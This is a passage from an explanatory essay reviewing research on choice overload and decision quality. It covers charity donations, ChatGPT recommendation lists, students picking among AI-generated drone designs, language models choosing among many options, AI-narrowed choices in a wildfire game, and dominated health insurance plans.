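The two groups had already argued about the average in 2010. In *Commentary on Scheibehenne, Greifeneder, and Todd Choice Overload*, Chernev and his colleagues objected that an average across all conditions isn't informative when several things determine the effect. Similarly, a drug that helped half of patients and harmed the other half equally would have an average effect of zero, but a doctor would be wrong to call it inactive. They thought researchers should ask when choice overload happens, since earlier studies had already shown that it does.

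The journal didn't give Scheibehenne and colleagues the chance to respond, so they wrote *Reply to Chernev, Böckenholt, & Goodman (2010), Choice overload* in 2011. They said they had originally left out conditions in which people had firm preferences or were under time pressure, and had added them at the request of reviewers, one of whom co-wrote the commentary. Without these conditions, the average effect across the remaining 56 comparisons was 0.04. The highest average they got by excluding comparisons was 0.14, after they also removed all their own experiments, and it was still compatible with no effect.

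They also worried that the hypothesis was becoming "a moving goalpost". Most of the experiments they had collected tested only whether a larger set did harm. If researchers respond to every failure by adding another condition for overload, no result can count against the hypothesis.

If you know only that somebody chose from 30 options instead of six, the average gives you no reason to think she is worse off, though some people may be. But to use the drug, the doctor needs to know in advance which patients it will harm. Similarly, the four factors are useful only if a designer can judge them before people start choosing, and Scheibehenne and colleagues found no condition that reliably produced overload.

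Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*, suggest a way to explain the conflicting results. Suppose that satisfaction rises as people get more options, reaches a peak and then falls. If the peak comes at a different number for different people and tasks, experiments that compare only two set sizes will contradict each other.

For example, assume that satisfaction depends only on how far the number of options is from the ideal number, and that an experimenter compares six options with 24:

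| Ideal number of options | Distance from 6 | Distance from 24 | What the experimenter finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (someone in a hurry) | 4 | 14 | Fewer is better |
| 15 | 9 | 9 | No difference |
| 20 (someone who knows the product) | 14 | 4 | More is better |

The curve has the same shape in every row, and only its peak moves. Zhang and Xu show mathematically that a particular pattern of disagreement between experiments is likely only if satisfaction rises and then falls, and the peak moves. They find that pattern in the published results. Their explanation also fits the results of Scheibehenne and colleagues, who looked for a single curve linking overload to the size of the larger set and found almost nothing. If Zhang and Xu are right, an AI system can't rely on one ideal number of proposals for everybody.

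### Forty charities instead of five

People can also suffer from having too few options. *On the advantages and disadvantages of choice* (Misuraca, Nixon and colleagues, 2024) links having a choice with better performance, stronger motivation and greater life satisfaction. Some researchers call the harm from too little choice "choice deprivation".

*Let Me Think About It* (Yeganloo, Moran and Jafri, 2025) found signs of choice deprivation in charitable giving, where the researchers had expected overload. They recruited British adults who had given at least £50 to charity in the past year. Each participant picked one of four causes, such as animal welfare, and then saw either five or 40 local charities that worked on it. In each of two rounds, participants had 100 tokens, worth £1.25, to donate or keep. The main results cover 2,248 people.

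Among people who could give to only one charity per round, the average donation was 62.9 tokens with five charities and 66.3 with 40, a difference of about 4p. The researchers had predicted that more charities would lower donations. A gap at least this large in either direction would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The evidence was stronger when they included people who could divide their tokens among several charities, and in that larger group seeing 40 charities raised donations by about five tokens. Letting people divide their tokens had a much bigger effect, of about 16 tokens.

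People who saw the long list of 40 charities in both rounds were more satisfied with their decision than those who saw the short list of five twice (3.75 out of 5, compared with 3.60), but they also felt more regret and found the choice harder. This counts against Chernev and colleagues' conclusion that satisfaction, regret, putting off a choice and switching to another option are interchangeable measures of overload. Here, which list a researcher recommended would have depended on whether they measured only satisfaction or only regret.

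The experiment was also a fairly easy test, because participants had already narrowed down what they wanted by choosing a cause first, and they had all given to charity recently. Yeganloo and colleagues mention an Indonesian study with the opposite result, where people gave most when they saw three potential recipients, less with eight and least with ten. Those recipients were individuals with photographs and detailed stories, which take more time and emotional effort to compare than a list of local charities.

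### Sixty suggestions from ChatGPT

A chatbot can easily add suggestions to a list because, unlike an online shop, it doesn't have to stock them. *Decisions with ChatGPT* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies of how people react to such lists. People responded well to as many as 60 recommendations, about twice as many as the larger sets in most overload experiments. They didn't respond as well to long lists from a human. When asked directly which adviser they preferred, people generally chose ChatGPT, especially if there were many options.

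Kim and colleagues attribute this to perceived accuracy. They argue that people expect ChatGPT to tailor its suggestions to their request, so they see a long list as 60 good matches rather than 60 things to sort through. But that impression isn't evidence that the suggestions are accurate, because a chatbot can produce the sixtieth hotel as easily as the first, whereas a travel agent would have to look up all 60. The studies measured satisfaction with the recommendations and intention to buy, so they don't show whether people with longer lists ended up in better hotels.

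Users can ask a chatbot to shorten a long list. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT for trip planning*, tested this in five experiments and report a negative effect when ChatGPT cut down its own initial travel recommendations. This may be because people who have seen the full list wonder what they lost. The researchers favour a process in which the traveller and the chatbot share the work.

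Both sets of studies date from soon after ChatGPT's release, when its ability to write a long, fluent list was still a novelty. People who now use such systems every day may be less impressed by a long list. Still, the studies suggest that people judge the same number of options differently depending on who they think produced them.

### Liking the choice and choosing well

Studies of choice overload mostly measure whether people choose at all, whether they regret their choice and how satisfied they are with it. None of these measures decision quality, and they can move in a different direction from it.

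Suppose that the baker is choosing a logo. If the quality of the drafts varied in the way people's heights do, the best of six would be about 1.3 standard deviations above average and the best of 24 about 1.9. She could pick a better logo from the larger set and still like it less, because she also saw three others that were nearly as good and keeps thinking about them. With six mediocre drafts she might settle on one quickly and feel fine about it. A survey would then favour the smaller set, even though it left her with a worse logo. (She might also fail to find the best of the 24, which is what an experiment with AI-generated drone designs tested.)

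Putting off a choice is also hard to interpret. Scheibehenne and colleagues point out that a person who doesn't choose may be procrastinating, prefer what she already has, or have decided that the benefit isn't worth the effort. A big display can also be a sign that there are good options elsewhere, which makes it sensible to wait. The 141 shoppers who saw 24 jams and didn't use the coupon may have been overwhelmed, but nobody checked whether they were worse off without the jam.

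Putting off a choice can do more harm when something depends on it. A worker who never picks a pension fund, for example, may lose years of saving. Iyengar and two colleagues found that companies offering more retirement funds had lower participation in their pension plans, although this was a correlation and the companies may have differed in other ways. When a person doesn't choose between an AI system's proposals, she loses time if the system waits for her, but if it goes ahead after an hour with the option it ranks highest, a list long enough to put her off would in effect hand the decision to the system.

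Satisfaction ratings are ambiguous too. When researchers ask people how satisfied they are, they usually want to know about the chosen option, but participants may also be thinking about the process of choosing or the whole experience. Someone who chose from 30 chocolates might give a low rating because choosing was tiring, not because the chocolate was bad. She might also have picked a strange flavour to find out what it was like, and be happy she tried it even though she hated it.

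### People who can't say what they want

Of the four factors, preference uncertainty matters most for the comparison between judging and specifying. Someone who knows exactly what she wants can write it down, so she doesn't need to see many options. Seeing options is supposed to help people who can't describe what they want but hope to recognise it. According to Chernev and colleagues, these people are also the most likely to suffer from overload.

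A clear preference works as a filter, so a baker who wants a blue logo with a loaf on it can reject most drafts at a glance. A baker without one has to consider each draft properly while also deciding whether she cares more about colour or lettering. If Slovic is right that people construct many preferences on the spot, every extra draft makes both tasks longer.

Alexander Chernev's own experiments fit this explanation. In all three that Scheibehenne and colleagues included, the larger set helped people who had an ideal product in mind and harmed those who didn't. But a lack of firm preferences doesn't seem to be enough to cause overload. In 58 of the 63 comparisons, participants had no strong preferences or expertise, and overload still didn't appear reliably.

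Lindkvist and Luke's *Set Size and Donation Behavior* (2022) tested the idea with sets of charities in 16 different sizes. Set size made no significant difference to whether people donated, however certain they were of their preferences. The researchers note that their task was probably easy, with little information about each charity and no time limit. Large sets may put uncertain people off mainly when the task is also difficult. If so, a large set of AI proposals could put people off, since a person who asks for a research plan or software may have to choose among long, technical documents in a field she doesn't know.

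Some research points the other way. An online reference entry on *choice overload* cites work by Liat Hadar and Sanjay Sood (2014), which suggests offering people more choice in areas where they feel ignorant, such as wine, and less where they feel knowledgeable, such as soft drinks. Someone who knows nothing about wine may want a large selection because it shows her what exists. An experiment that measures only how she feels about the bottle she picked could miss this benefit.

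Designers can make a long list of options easier to choose from by arranging it well, rather than shortening it. In the coffee experiment by Cassie Mogilner and two colleagues, a larger selection made people less satisfied only when it wasn't sorted into categories. Categories show people with vague tastes how the options differ, so they can first decide whether they want something nutty or something fruity and then look at five coffees instead of 50.

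A rough description can partly serve the same purpose, as it did for the people who ranked gaits for a "happy" robot. The baker could likewise split a large set into rounds by asking for one draft in each of six styles, then asking for more in the style she likes best. She would learn something about her taste from the first round before having to compare logos that differ only in their details. But a poor first draft could lead her to reject the style that would have suited her best before she saw more of it.

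## Picking the best drone from 2, 8 or 16 AI-generated designs

In *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone*, Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2025) asked 156 students to pick the best drone from sets of two, eight and 16 AI-generated designs. The researchers had simulated each drone's performance, so they could score how well the students chose, which most studies of choice overload don't measure.

### Three problems in three formats

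Twenty-nine of the students flew drones or had them as a hobby, and the other 127 were taking an engineering design course. Each student worked on three design problems. In one, a fire department wanted a drone that could hover for a long time near a wildfire, climb quickly, carry at least 10 kg of cameras and sensors, and stay steady in a crosswind.

Participants answered each problem three times, apparently always in this order: from interactive 3D pictures, from performance figures, and from both together. The figures were each drone's hover time, range, weight, top speed, battery voltage, cost and maximum lift.

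The researchers decided which drone was best with a standard engineering method called TOPSIS. It imagines an ideal drone that has the best value in the set on every attribute, and a worst drone that has every worst value. Each real drone then gets the score

$$C = \frac{d_{\text{worst}}}{d_{\text{ideal}} + d_{\text{worst}}}$$

where each $d$ is the drone's distance from one of these imaginary drones. A score of 1 would match the ideal. Xu and colleagues gave equal weight to hover time, cost, maximum lift and effective lift, which is the maximum lift minus the drone's own weight.

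### Figures alone did best

The share of people who picked the drone with the highest score was:

| Designs shown | Pictures only | Figures only | Both | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 97% | 64% | 50% |
| 8 | 1.3% | 48% | 30% | 12.5% |
| 16 | 0.6% | 41% | 24% | 6.25% |

People who saw only pictures did much worse than if they had picked at random. Adding pictures to the numbers also lowered accuracy, whether people chose from 2, 8 or 16 designs. The engineering students and the hobbyists showed the same pattern, although the hobbyists' drop with 16 designs could have been due to chance.

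Whether accuracy fell as the sets grew depends on how you adjust for guessing. With figures only, people did 1.9 times as well as chance with two designs and 6.6 times as well with 16. But nobody can do more than twice as well as chance with two options, so this ratio favors larger sets. Another measure is how much of the gap between chance and perfect accuracy people closed. With figures only, this was 94% with two designs, 40% with eight and 37% with 16. By that measure, choosing from eight designs was much harder than choosing from two, but going from eight to 16 made little difference.

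### The appeal of symmetrical drones

In the problem with two designs, 89% of people who saw only pictures chose a conventional drone with six propellers, all level with its body. The alternative had four propellers, at least one of them above or below the body. It could hover twice as long and lift nearly twice as much, and it cost $187 less. When they saw these numbers instead of the pictures, 155 people chose the alternative, but 55 of them switched to the conventional drone when they saw the pictures again.

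Pictures drew people to conventional designs in the larger sets too. When choosing from 16 drones, 16% of people picked a tidy six-propeller model that cost $2,218 and could hover for only one minute, the shortest time in the set. Evaluability theory would predict something like this, since a lopsided frame is easy for anyone to see.

Some participants gave sensible reasons. They expected symmetrical drones to be more reliable and easier to manufacture and maintain. One wrote of the design with the best figures, "I don't think it would actually work in real life". Another reasoned that a strange-looking drone's shape might explain its performance.

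The study can't show that the sceptics were wrong. Xu and colleagues told participants that the designs might not work in reality and asked them to consider things the simulation could have missed, but they calculated the right answer from the simulated figures alone. A student who correctly saw that a drone would wobble in a crosswind would have lost accuracy by acting on it, while people who saw only the figures had nothing outside the score to distract them. The pictures clearly drew people away from what the simulator measured, but somebody would have to build and fly the drones to find out whether the pictures led people to choose worse ones.

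### Harder problems in the larger sets

Each set size came with its own design problem, so the study can't separate the effect of more options from the effect of a harder choice. The problems do seem to have differed in difficulty. Here is the best drone in each set beside the rival that most people chose when they saw only figures:

| | Hover time | Maximum lift | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 2 | 429 seconds | 50 kg | $657 |
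| Its rival | 212 seconds | 27 kg | $845 |
| Best of 8 | 307 seconds | 45 kg | $995 |
| Its main rival | 309 seconds | 11 kg | $623 |
| Best of 16 | 238 seconds | 241 kg | $1,584 |
| Its main rival | 210 seconds | 66 kg | $646 |

With two designs, the worse drone's only advantage was that it weighed 160 grams less. In the larger sets, people had to decide whether more lift was worth several hundred dollars, which would have been difficult even with only those two drones to compare. The answer also depended on how the researchers weighted the parts of the score. For example, cost made up a quarter of the score, although the wildfire problem didn't mention it.

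Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't set out to test set size. But they gave half of the engineering students the 16 designs before the eight, and the order made no significant difference. They also changed their definition of the best drone after collecting the data. The drastic difference they had originally found between the results for eight and 16 designs disappeared under the new definition.

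The researchers recommend that design software show fewer options at once, partly because people can hold only a few things in mind. That may be good advice, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. A better test would draw sets of different sizes at random from one pool of drones, with the same requirements each time.

### Near misses

Accuracy counts only choices of the best drone, so choosing the second-best scores the same as choosing the worst. This matters a lot in the problem with 16 designs. When people saw pictures as well as figures, the share who chose the best drone fell from 41% to 24%, while the share who chose one conventional drone, apparently the second-best of the 16, rose from 9% to 36%.

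Many of the people who switched to the conventional drone had previously chosen a worse design. Of the 38 who had picked the main alternative in the table, 21 switched to the conventional drone. It cost $160 more and hovered for 15 seconds less, but it could lift 154 kg instead of 66 kg.

The drones people chose had an average score of 0.59 with figures only and 0.58 with both figures and pictures, according to a rough recalculation from the published data using the standard TOPSIS formula. Adding the pictures made people much less likely to find the best drone, but barely changed the average score of their choices. With pictures only, the average was about 0.37, close to the 0.39 that random choice would give.

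In the set of eight, one drone could lift far more than the rest, and everyone who missed it ended up with something much worse. With this set, adding pictures lowered the average score from about 0.55 to 0.46.

### Why a larger set can still give better results

The best option in a larger set is usually better than the best in a smaller one, so a person can end up with a better option even if they pick the best one less often. A simple formula shows when this happens.

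Suppose the true quality of the options follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The judge sees only perceived quality, which also follows a bell curve and has a correlation of $r$ with true quality. If $r$ is 1, she judges perfectly, and if it is 0, she is guessing. She picks the option that looks best to her.

If perceived and true quality are jointly normal, an option's true quality is on average $r$ times its perceived quality. An option that looks 2 standard deviations above average to a judge with $r = 0.5$ will on average be only 1 above. The expected true quality of her pick is therefore

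$$E = r\,m_n$$

where $m_n$ is the average value of the highest of $n$ random draws from the bell curve. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.42 for eight and 1.77 for 16.

Take a poor judge with $r = 0.25$. The chances below that she finds the truly best option come from simulations in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a web page on the statistics of extremes:

| Options | Chance of picking the best | Average quality of her pick |
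|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58% | 0.14 |
| 8 | 21% | 0.36 |
| 16 | 13% | 0.44 |

Her accuracy falls by more than three-quarters because finding the best of 16 options is harder than finding the better of two, even though she judges each option exactly as well as before. Yet the average quality of her pick triples.

In practice, people may judge less well when they have more to look at. Sixteen options still give a better result than two as long as

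$$1.77\,r_{16} > 0.56\,r_2, \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{r_{16}}{r_2} > 0.32$$

Choosing from eight designs instead of two gives a better pick unless $r$ falls below about a third of its earlier value. Going from eight to 16 is much harder to justify, because $r$ has to stay above about 80% of its earlier value.

You can apply this loosely to the people who saw both pictures and figures. The chance of picking the better of two options is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \arcsin(r)/\pi$, so their 64% accuracy corresponds to an $r$ of about 0.42. Sixteen designs would then be worse than two only if $r$ fell below about 0.13. A judge with $r = 0.25$ finds the best of 16 designs 13% of the time. These people found it 24% of the time, so their $r$ was probably well above the 0.13 threshold. This is only an illustration, because the drones weren't random draws from a bell curve and everyone judged the same ones.

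The people who saw only pictures did worse than chance, which corresponds to a negative $r$. A larger set makes such a judge's choice worse, because it gives her more chances to find a design that looks good but isn't.

The formula can also help a judge decide how many options to look at. Suppose she has 16 minutes to divide equally among the options, and $r$ is 0.5 when she spends one minute on each. If her errors average out as she looks for longer, $r$ rises to 0.63 at two minutes per option and 0.85 at eight. The expected quality of her pick is then 0.48 with two options, 0.90 with eight and 0.88 with 16, so eight is much better than two and slightly better than 16.

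All this assumes that the extra options are as good on average as the first ones, and that they really differ. Sixteen nearly identical logos are hardly better than two. The judge also has to look at every option, and the improvement has to be worth her time. Her errors must follow a bell curve, because if she occasionally makes an enormous mistake, the option that looks best out of 1,000 may be the one she has misjudged most badly. Finally, the formula assumes that the proposer isn't trying to exploit her mistakes.

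### Letting an AI make the first cut

Language models, like people, struggle with large sets of options, so they may not be reliable at cutting 1,000 drones down to a handful that someone has time to inspect. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave models between five and 160 options, exactly one of which was correct. The models had to pick the passage that matched a question in some tasks and a patient's diagnosis in others.

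| Model and task | 5 options | 160 options |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, passages | 88% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, passages | 95% | 62% |
| Qwen3-30B, passages | 99% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4, diagnoses | 98.5% | 77.5% |

GPT-5.4's accuracy fell further, to 49%, with 640 options. All of these results are far above chance, which is 0.6% with 160 options. As with the drones, lower accuracy doesn't necessarily mean the models got worse at judging each option, because every added option is another chance to make a mistake.

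As the sets grew, the models increasingly favoured options near the top of the list. On the diagnosis task with 160 options, three smaller models picked from the first fifth of the list between 46% and 81% of the time, although the correct answers were spread evenly. Longer text doesn't explain most of the decline in accuracy, because adding thousands of irrelevant words to a short list lowered accuracy by at most a few percentage points on most tests.

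Lin and colleagues tried two remedies on Llama with 160 passages. The first divided the options into small groups and ran a knockout tournament, which raised accuracy from 57.5% to 71%. However, a good option that lost early couldn't return, and this happened more often as the sets grew. The second had the model choose several times from shuffled lists and then pick among its choices, which raised accuracy to 76.5%. That result is uncertain, because a repeat with five random seeds, apparently on the same model and task, gave only 54%.

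These tests gave no credit for near misses, so they don't show how serious the mistakes would be. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) had AI assistants order meals for customers in a simulated market and measured each order's value to the customer minus its price. When the assistants received 100 search results instead of three, the total fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to do minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

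The selection formula doesn't apply to this market, because most of the assistants contacted only a few restaurants no matter how many they saw. They also tended to accept the first offer. The additional search results probably matched the customer's request less well than the first three, so they added more distractions than good options. The assistants used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Still, the experiment shows that a larger set can lower both the quality of a choice and the chance of finding the best option.

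Making a shortlist is easier for a model, though, because the list only has to include a good option. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,600 people who played a wildfire-fighting game. The forest was a grid of 100 squares, and on each turn the player put out the fire in one burning square, aiming to save as many squares as possible.

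An AI agent trained on the game gave every burning square a score from 0 to 1. Players could choose only squares whose scores were within a set distance of the highest. If one square was clearly best, a player might have no real choice, but if several were nearly tied, she could pick any of them. The researchers tried dozens of distances, from one that left almost no choice to one that allowed every square.

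With a cutoff of about 0.1, players did about 30% better than people who chose freely and 2.3% better than the AI agent alone. Most of the improvement came from the agent, which was much better than unaided players, but people added something by choosing among the options it rated nearly equal. Straitouri and colleagues found the best cutoff by testing it on players, which may slightly exaggerate the small advantage over the AI alone. They also note that the study used only one toy game.

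The filter worked partly because the agent knew the goal and had practised it. For drones, software could easily rank 1,000 designs by their simulated figures once somebody had specified how much lift is worth in dollars. An engineer could then look at pictures of the best ten and consider what the simulator left out, such as whether an odd frame would be hard to repair. Xu and colleagues suggest a similar order, figures before pictures, so that people don't reject unusual designs on sight. The engineer could catch a bad drone that the software had ranked too highly, but she wouldn't see any good ones it had ranked below the top ten.

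## Health insurance menus in which some plans are always worse

Some employers' health insurance menus include dominated plans, which leave an employee worse off than another plan on the same menu no matter how healthy or ill she turns out to be. Mistakes are therefore easier to identify here than in the case of the students who rejected odd-looking drones, where only a flight test could show whether they were wrong.

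### A lower deductible that costs more than it can save

An American employee typically pays for health insurance in two main ways. The premium is a fixed charge she pays even if she never sees a doctor. The deductible is the amount of her medical bills she must cover each year before the insurer starts to pay. Plans with lower deductibles normally have higher premiums, which can be a sensible trade for someone who expects to be ill or dislikes risk.

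In *Choose to Lose* (2017), the economists Saurabh Bhargava, George Loewenstein and Justin Sydnor examined the health plan choices of 23,894 employees at a US firm. The firm offered a large menu of plans that differed only in their premiums and in how they split medical bills between the employee and the insurer, so employees didn't have to compare lists of doctors. The firm had priced the plans so that nearly every one with a lower deductible cost more in extra premiums than the lower deductible could ever save.

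Here is a made-up pair of this kind. Plan L has a $500 deductible and costs $1,600 a year in premiums. Plan H has a $1,000 deductible and costs $1,000. Assume that each plan pays all bills above the deductible. The employee's total cost for the year is then

$$\text{total cost} = \text{premium} + \min(\text{medical bills},\ \text{deductible})$$

where "min" means the smaller of the two amounts.

| Medical bills in the year | Total cost, Plan L | Total cost, Plan H | Extra cost of Plan L |
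|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,600 | $1,000 | $600 |
| $500 | $2,100 | $1,500 | $600 |
| $750 | $2,100 | $1,750 | $350 |
| $1,000 | $2,100 | $2,000 | $100 |
| $50,000 | $2,100 | $2,000 | $100 |

Plan L charges $600 more to save the employee at most $500, so she loses at least $100. Real plans often also require employees to pay a share of the bills above the deductible. If that share were 20% in both plans, the lower deductible would save her at most $400, and she would lose at least $200.

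Most of the employees chose dominated plans, and their excess spending equaled 24% of their premiums. Low-income employees were more likely to make this mistake, and most people didn't switch to a better plan when they could the following year.

An employee with no savings might knowingly pay extra because $600 spread over a year is easier to find than $1,000 in the week of an accident. But she would be paying $600 for certain to avoid a possible extra bill of $500, and she could have saved the same $600 herself by the end of the year. Her reason for paying extra is strongest if she falls ill in January, before she has had time to save.

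Other researchers have found the same behaviour elsewhere. *Links Between Puzzles in Household Finance* (2024), which examines employees' benefit choices at a large public university, cites several studies of people in dominated health plans. It compares this behaviour with another well-known puzzle, in which employees save too little to collect their employer's full matching pension contribution.

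Menus with dominated plans also seem to be common. Liu and Sydnor (2022), in *Dominated Options in Health-Insurance Plans*, studied firms that offered both a high-deductible and a low-deductible plan. They estimate that at roughly half of these firms, the high-deductible plan financially dominated the other across a wide range of medical needs, and that choosing it would typically save over $500 a year.

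Employers can offer dominated plans without trying to trick employees. Liu and Sydnor think employers may simply pass on the difference in the plans' average costs. If people who expect high medical bills mostly choose the low-deductible plan, the average cost of covering its members rises, and so does its premium. The difference in premiums can then exceed the difference in deductibles, even though every price reflects a real cost. An AI system that assembled options from existing products could also include dominated ones without intending to mislead.

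### Simpler menus and the same mistake

The length and complexity of the firm's menu probably weren't the main cause of the employees' mistake. Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor ran experiments in which people made hypothetical choices among plans, and people chose similarly even when the menus were far simpler.

The experiments also provided evidence against the idea that people understood the price of a low deductible and were willing to pay it. The researchers concluded that people chose worse plans mainly because they understood health insurance poorly. People didn't work out what each plan would cost them, and seem to have relied on simple rules, such as choosing a low deductible if they might get ill.

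A shorter list of plans won't correct a belief like that. An employee who doesn't know how a deductible works can choose the worse plan even when there are only two.

### Picking the cheapest of four or eight plans

Johnson, Hassin and colleagues (2013), in *Can Consumers Make Affordable Care Affordable?*, tested which kinds of help work. They ran six online experiments as the United States was opening its health insurance exchanges, the websites where people without cover through an employer can compare plans. Participants imagined insuring a family of three. The researchers told them how often the family would visit a doctor that year and what its other medical costs would be. Each person then tried to find the cheapest plan in a set of four and in a set of eight.

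Only people who had passed a test on insurance terms counted in the results. They also didn't have to predict their own health, which is probably the hardest part of a real decision. They just had to work out, for each plan,

$$12 \times \text{monthly premium} + \text{visits} \times \text{copayment} + \min(\text{other costs},\ \text{deductible})$$

where the copayment is a fixed charge for each visit.

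One group expected nine visits and $900 of other costs. Suppose that in another pair of plans, Plan A has a $320 monthly premium, a $10 copayment and a $300 deductible. It would cost this family $3,840 + $90 + $300 = $4,230. Plan B has a $260 monthly premium, a $25 copayment and an $800 deductible, so it would cost $3,120 + $225 + $800 = $4,145. Plan B is $85 cheaper, although its copayment and deductible are both more than twice as high.

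In the first experiment, 42% of people found the cheapest of four plans, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. With eight plans, 21% found it, which was not clearly better than the expected 12.5%. Paying people for right answers didn't help.

A calculator that displayed each plan's total annual cost did not solve the problem either, even though people only had to look for the smallest number. It made no clear difference in one experiment. In another, it cut the average overspend by $216, but people still picked the cheapest plan only 47% of the time and overspent by $364 on average.

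This seems to have happened because many people didn't treat all costs as equal. Johnson and colleagues inferred how much weight people gave to each kind of cost, much as market researchers do in conjoint analysis. A dollar of deductible put people off more than a dollar of premium, although both would come out of the same budget in the same year. The calculator reduced this bias but didn't remove it.

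Business students at Columbia University did much better, even without a calculator, choosing correctly 73% of the time and overspending by $126 on average. The two-fifths who reported using a spreadsheet were right 85% of the time. Most of the students had worked in consulting or finance, so they probably knew both what to calculate and how to do it.

In the last experiment, everyone received a short lesson on how to work out the annual cost and had to answer a question about it correctly. With the lesson alone, people still overspent by an average of $533, about a tenth of the price of the cheapest plan. People in one group also lost 10 cents of their payment for every $100 they overspent. They took 38% longer to decide and became more confident, but their choices didn't significantly improve.

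Two other kinds of help each reduced the average overspend. One was the calculator, now with an explanation of what it did and a test of whether people understood it. The other was a "smart default", where the website selected the cheapest plan in advance and people could change the selection. Together they brought the average down to $77, roughly the level of the business students.

People couldn't tell how well they were doing. Their average confidence was between 6.6 and 7.6 on a scale from 1 to 9 in three of the experiments. Confidence was almost unrelated to whether they were right (the correlation was 0.09), so an oversight system that asks for human help only when the judge feels unsure would have missed most of these mistakes.

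The success of the default is harder to interpret. About 21% of people who had it switched to another plan, which Johnson and colleagues take as a sign that people weren't accepting it mindlessly. But the default was always the cheapest plan, so by the study's own standard, everyone who switched made a mistake. People who kept it may have checked it or may have just clicked "next". To tell which, the researchers would have needed to include some bad defaults and see whether people rejected them. An AI's recommendation works like a default, and it may be wrong. The study shows how much a good recommendation can help, but it didn't test whether people would catch a bad one.

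The goal of the task could also be stated in one sentence: find the lowest total cost for a given number of visits and a given amount of other bills. Software with that instruction would choose correctly every time. Specifying would therefore have worked far better than judging here, because the participants knew exactly what they were supposed to want but had trouble applying it. A real buyer has to forecast her medical needs and may care about keeping her doctor, but she would still do better to state what she can and let software do the sums than to look for the cheapest plan by eye.

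Evidence from real markets doesn't suggest that experience cures the problem. Johnson and colleagues cite a study by Jason Abaluck and Jonathan Gruber of older Americans who chose prescription drug plans through Medicare, the public insurance programme. Only 12.2% picked the most cost-effective plan.

### Measuring how hard a comparison is

Two plans can be hard to compare even when one is much better. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, propose a way to measure this. Express every difference between two options in the same unit, such as dollars, and let $d_k$ be how much better one option is than the other on attribute $k$ (a negative number if it is worse). The ease of comparing them depends on

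$$\text{ratio} = \frac{|d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_n|}{|d_1| + |d_2| + \dots + |d_n|}$$

The numerator is the net difference in value between the two options. The denominator is the sum of the sizes of the differences on each attribute, regardless of which option they favour. If one option is at least as good on every attribute, no differences cancel out and the ratio is 1, its highest possible value. If large advantages on one side nearly cancel large advantages on the other, the ratio is close to 0.

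Three phone plans from the paper show how this works. Each has a monthly fee and a price per gigabyte of data. Suppose that a customer uses 10 gigabytes a month:

| | Monthly fee | Data for the month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | $11.00 | $34.50 | $45.50 |
| Plan 2 | $32.00 | $16.00 | $48.00 |
| Plan 3 | $10.95 | $44.50 | $55.45 |

Plan 1 is easy to compare with Plan 3. Its fee is 5 cents higher, but the data costs $10 less, so the ratio is 9.95/10.05, or 0.99. Plan 2 is much harder to compare with Plan 3. The customer pays $21.05 more in fees and $28.50 less for data, so the ratio is 7.45/49.55, or 0.15. Switching from Plan 3 to either plan would save her a similar amount, but only the switch to Plan 2 requires her to weigh two large sums against each other.

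The ratio also rises when somebody does part of the adding up for you. Shubatt and Yang compare an option that scores 10, 7 and 9 on three equally important attributes with one that scores 3, 15 and 5. The differences are 7, −8 and 4, so the ratio is 3/19, or 0.16. If the better option instead scores 3, 14 and 9, its total is still 26, but the differences shrink to 0, −1 and 4, and the ratio rises to 3/5. A cost calculator combines all the attributes into a single total, and comparing two unequal totals always gives a ratio of 1, the maximum.

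To test the measure, Shubatt and Yang asked people to choose phone plans for an imaginary customer whose data use they knew. Every question had a right answer, and participants could earn more by saving the customer money. Some questions appeared twice, and people changed their answer about 5% of the time when the ratio was near 1. At the lowest ratios, they changed it more than four times as often, made more mistakes, took longer and felt less certain. These patterns remained after the researchers accounted for how much the plans differed in total cost, so the difficulty of choosing between almost equally good plans doesn't fully explain them.

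The measure also worked for choices between lotteries, where the researchers used a version of the ratio based on how each lottery's prizes were distributed. People contradicted themselves 16% of the time on the easiest pairs and almost 30% on the hardest, so a person's choice is a less reliable sign of what she wants when the ratio is low. A system that learns from comparisons, as in RLHF, could give such choices less weight or ask about easier pairs. It would first need a rough idea of the person's priorities, though, because the ratio depends on how much each attribute matters to her.

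### Why dominance didn't help

Most employees at the firm chose dominated plans, even though comparing two plans should be easiest when one dominates the other, since there is nothing to trade off. The made-up Plans L and H show how people can end up choosing a dominated plan.

An employee sees two attributes, a premium and a deductible. Plan L has a higher premium and a lower deductible, so it looks like an ordinary trade-off. If she expects at least $1,000 of medical bills, Plan H saves her $600 in premiums and costs her $500 more through the deductible. The ratio is 100/1,100, or 0.09, which is even lower than for the difficult pair of phone plans.

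The table near the start of this section describes the same two plans by their total cost at each level of medical bills, and Plan H is cheaper in every row. If each row is treated as an attribute, all the differences favor Plan H and the ratio is 1. But the dominance appears only after somebody has converted premiums and deductibles into total cost. Shubatt and Yang acknowledge that their measure doesn't account for some cases of dominance being easier to see than others.

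To make the conversion, the employee has to realise that a deductible is the most she might have to pay towards her first bills, rather than a fee she will certainly pay. She also has to turn her premium into an annual sum. If it comes out of her pay every two weeks, the extra $600 a year appears as about $23 each time, which looks small beside a $500 difference in deductibles. Then she has to notice that the extra premium is always more than the lower deductible could save her.

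This is why seeing the options side by side wasn't enough. Comparing the dinner sets stopped people from paying more for the smaller one because they could see that the larger one contained the same plates. A table of insurance plans shows no such overlap, so an employee can see that a $500 deductible is lower than a $1,000 one and still draw the wrong conclusion about which plan is better.

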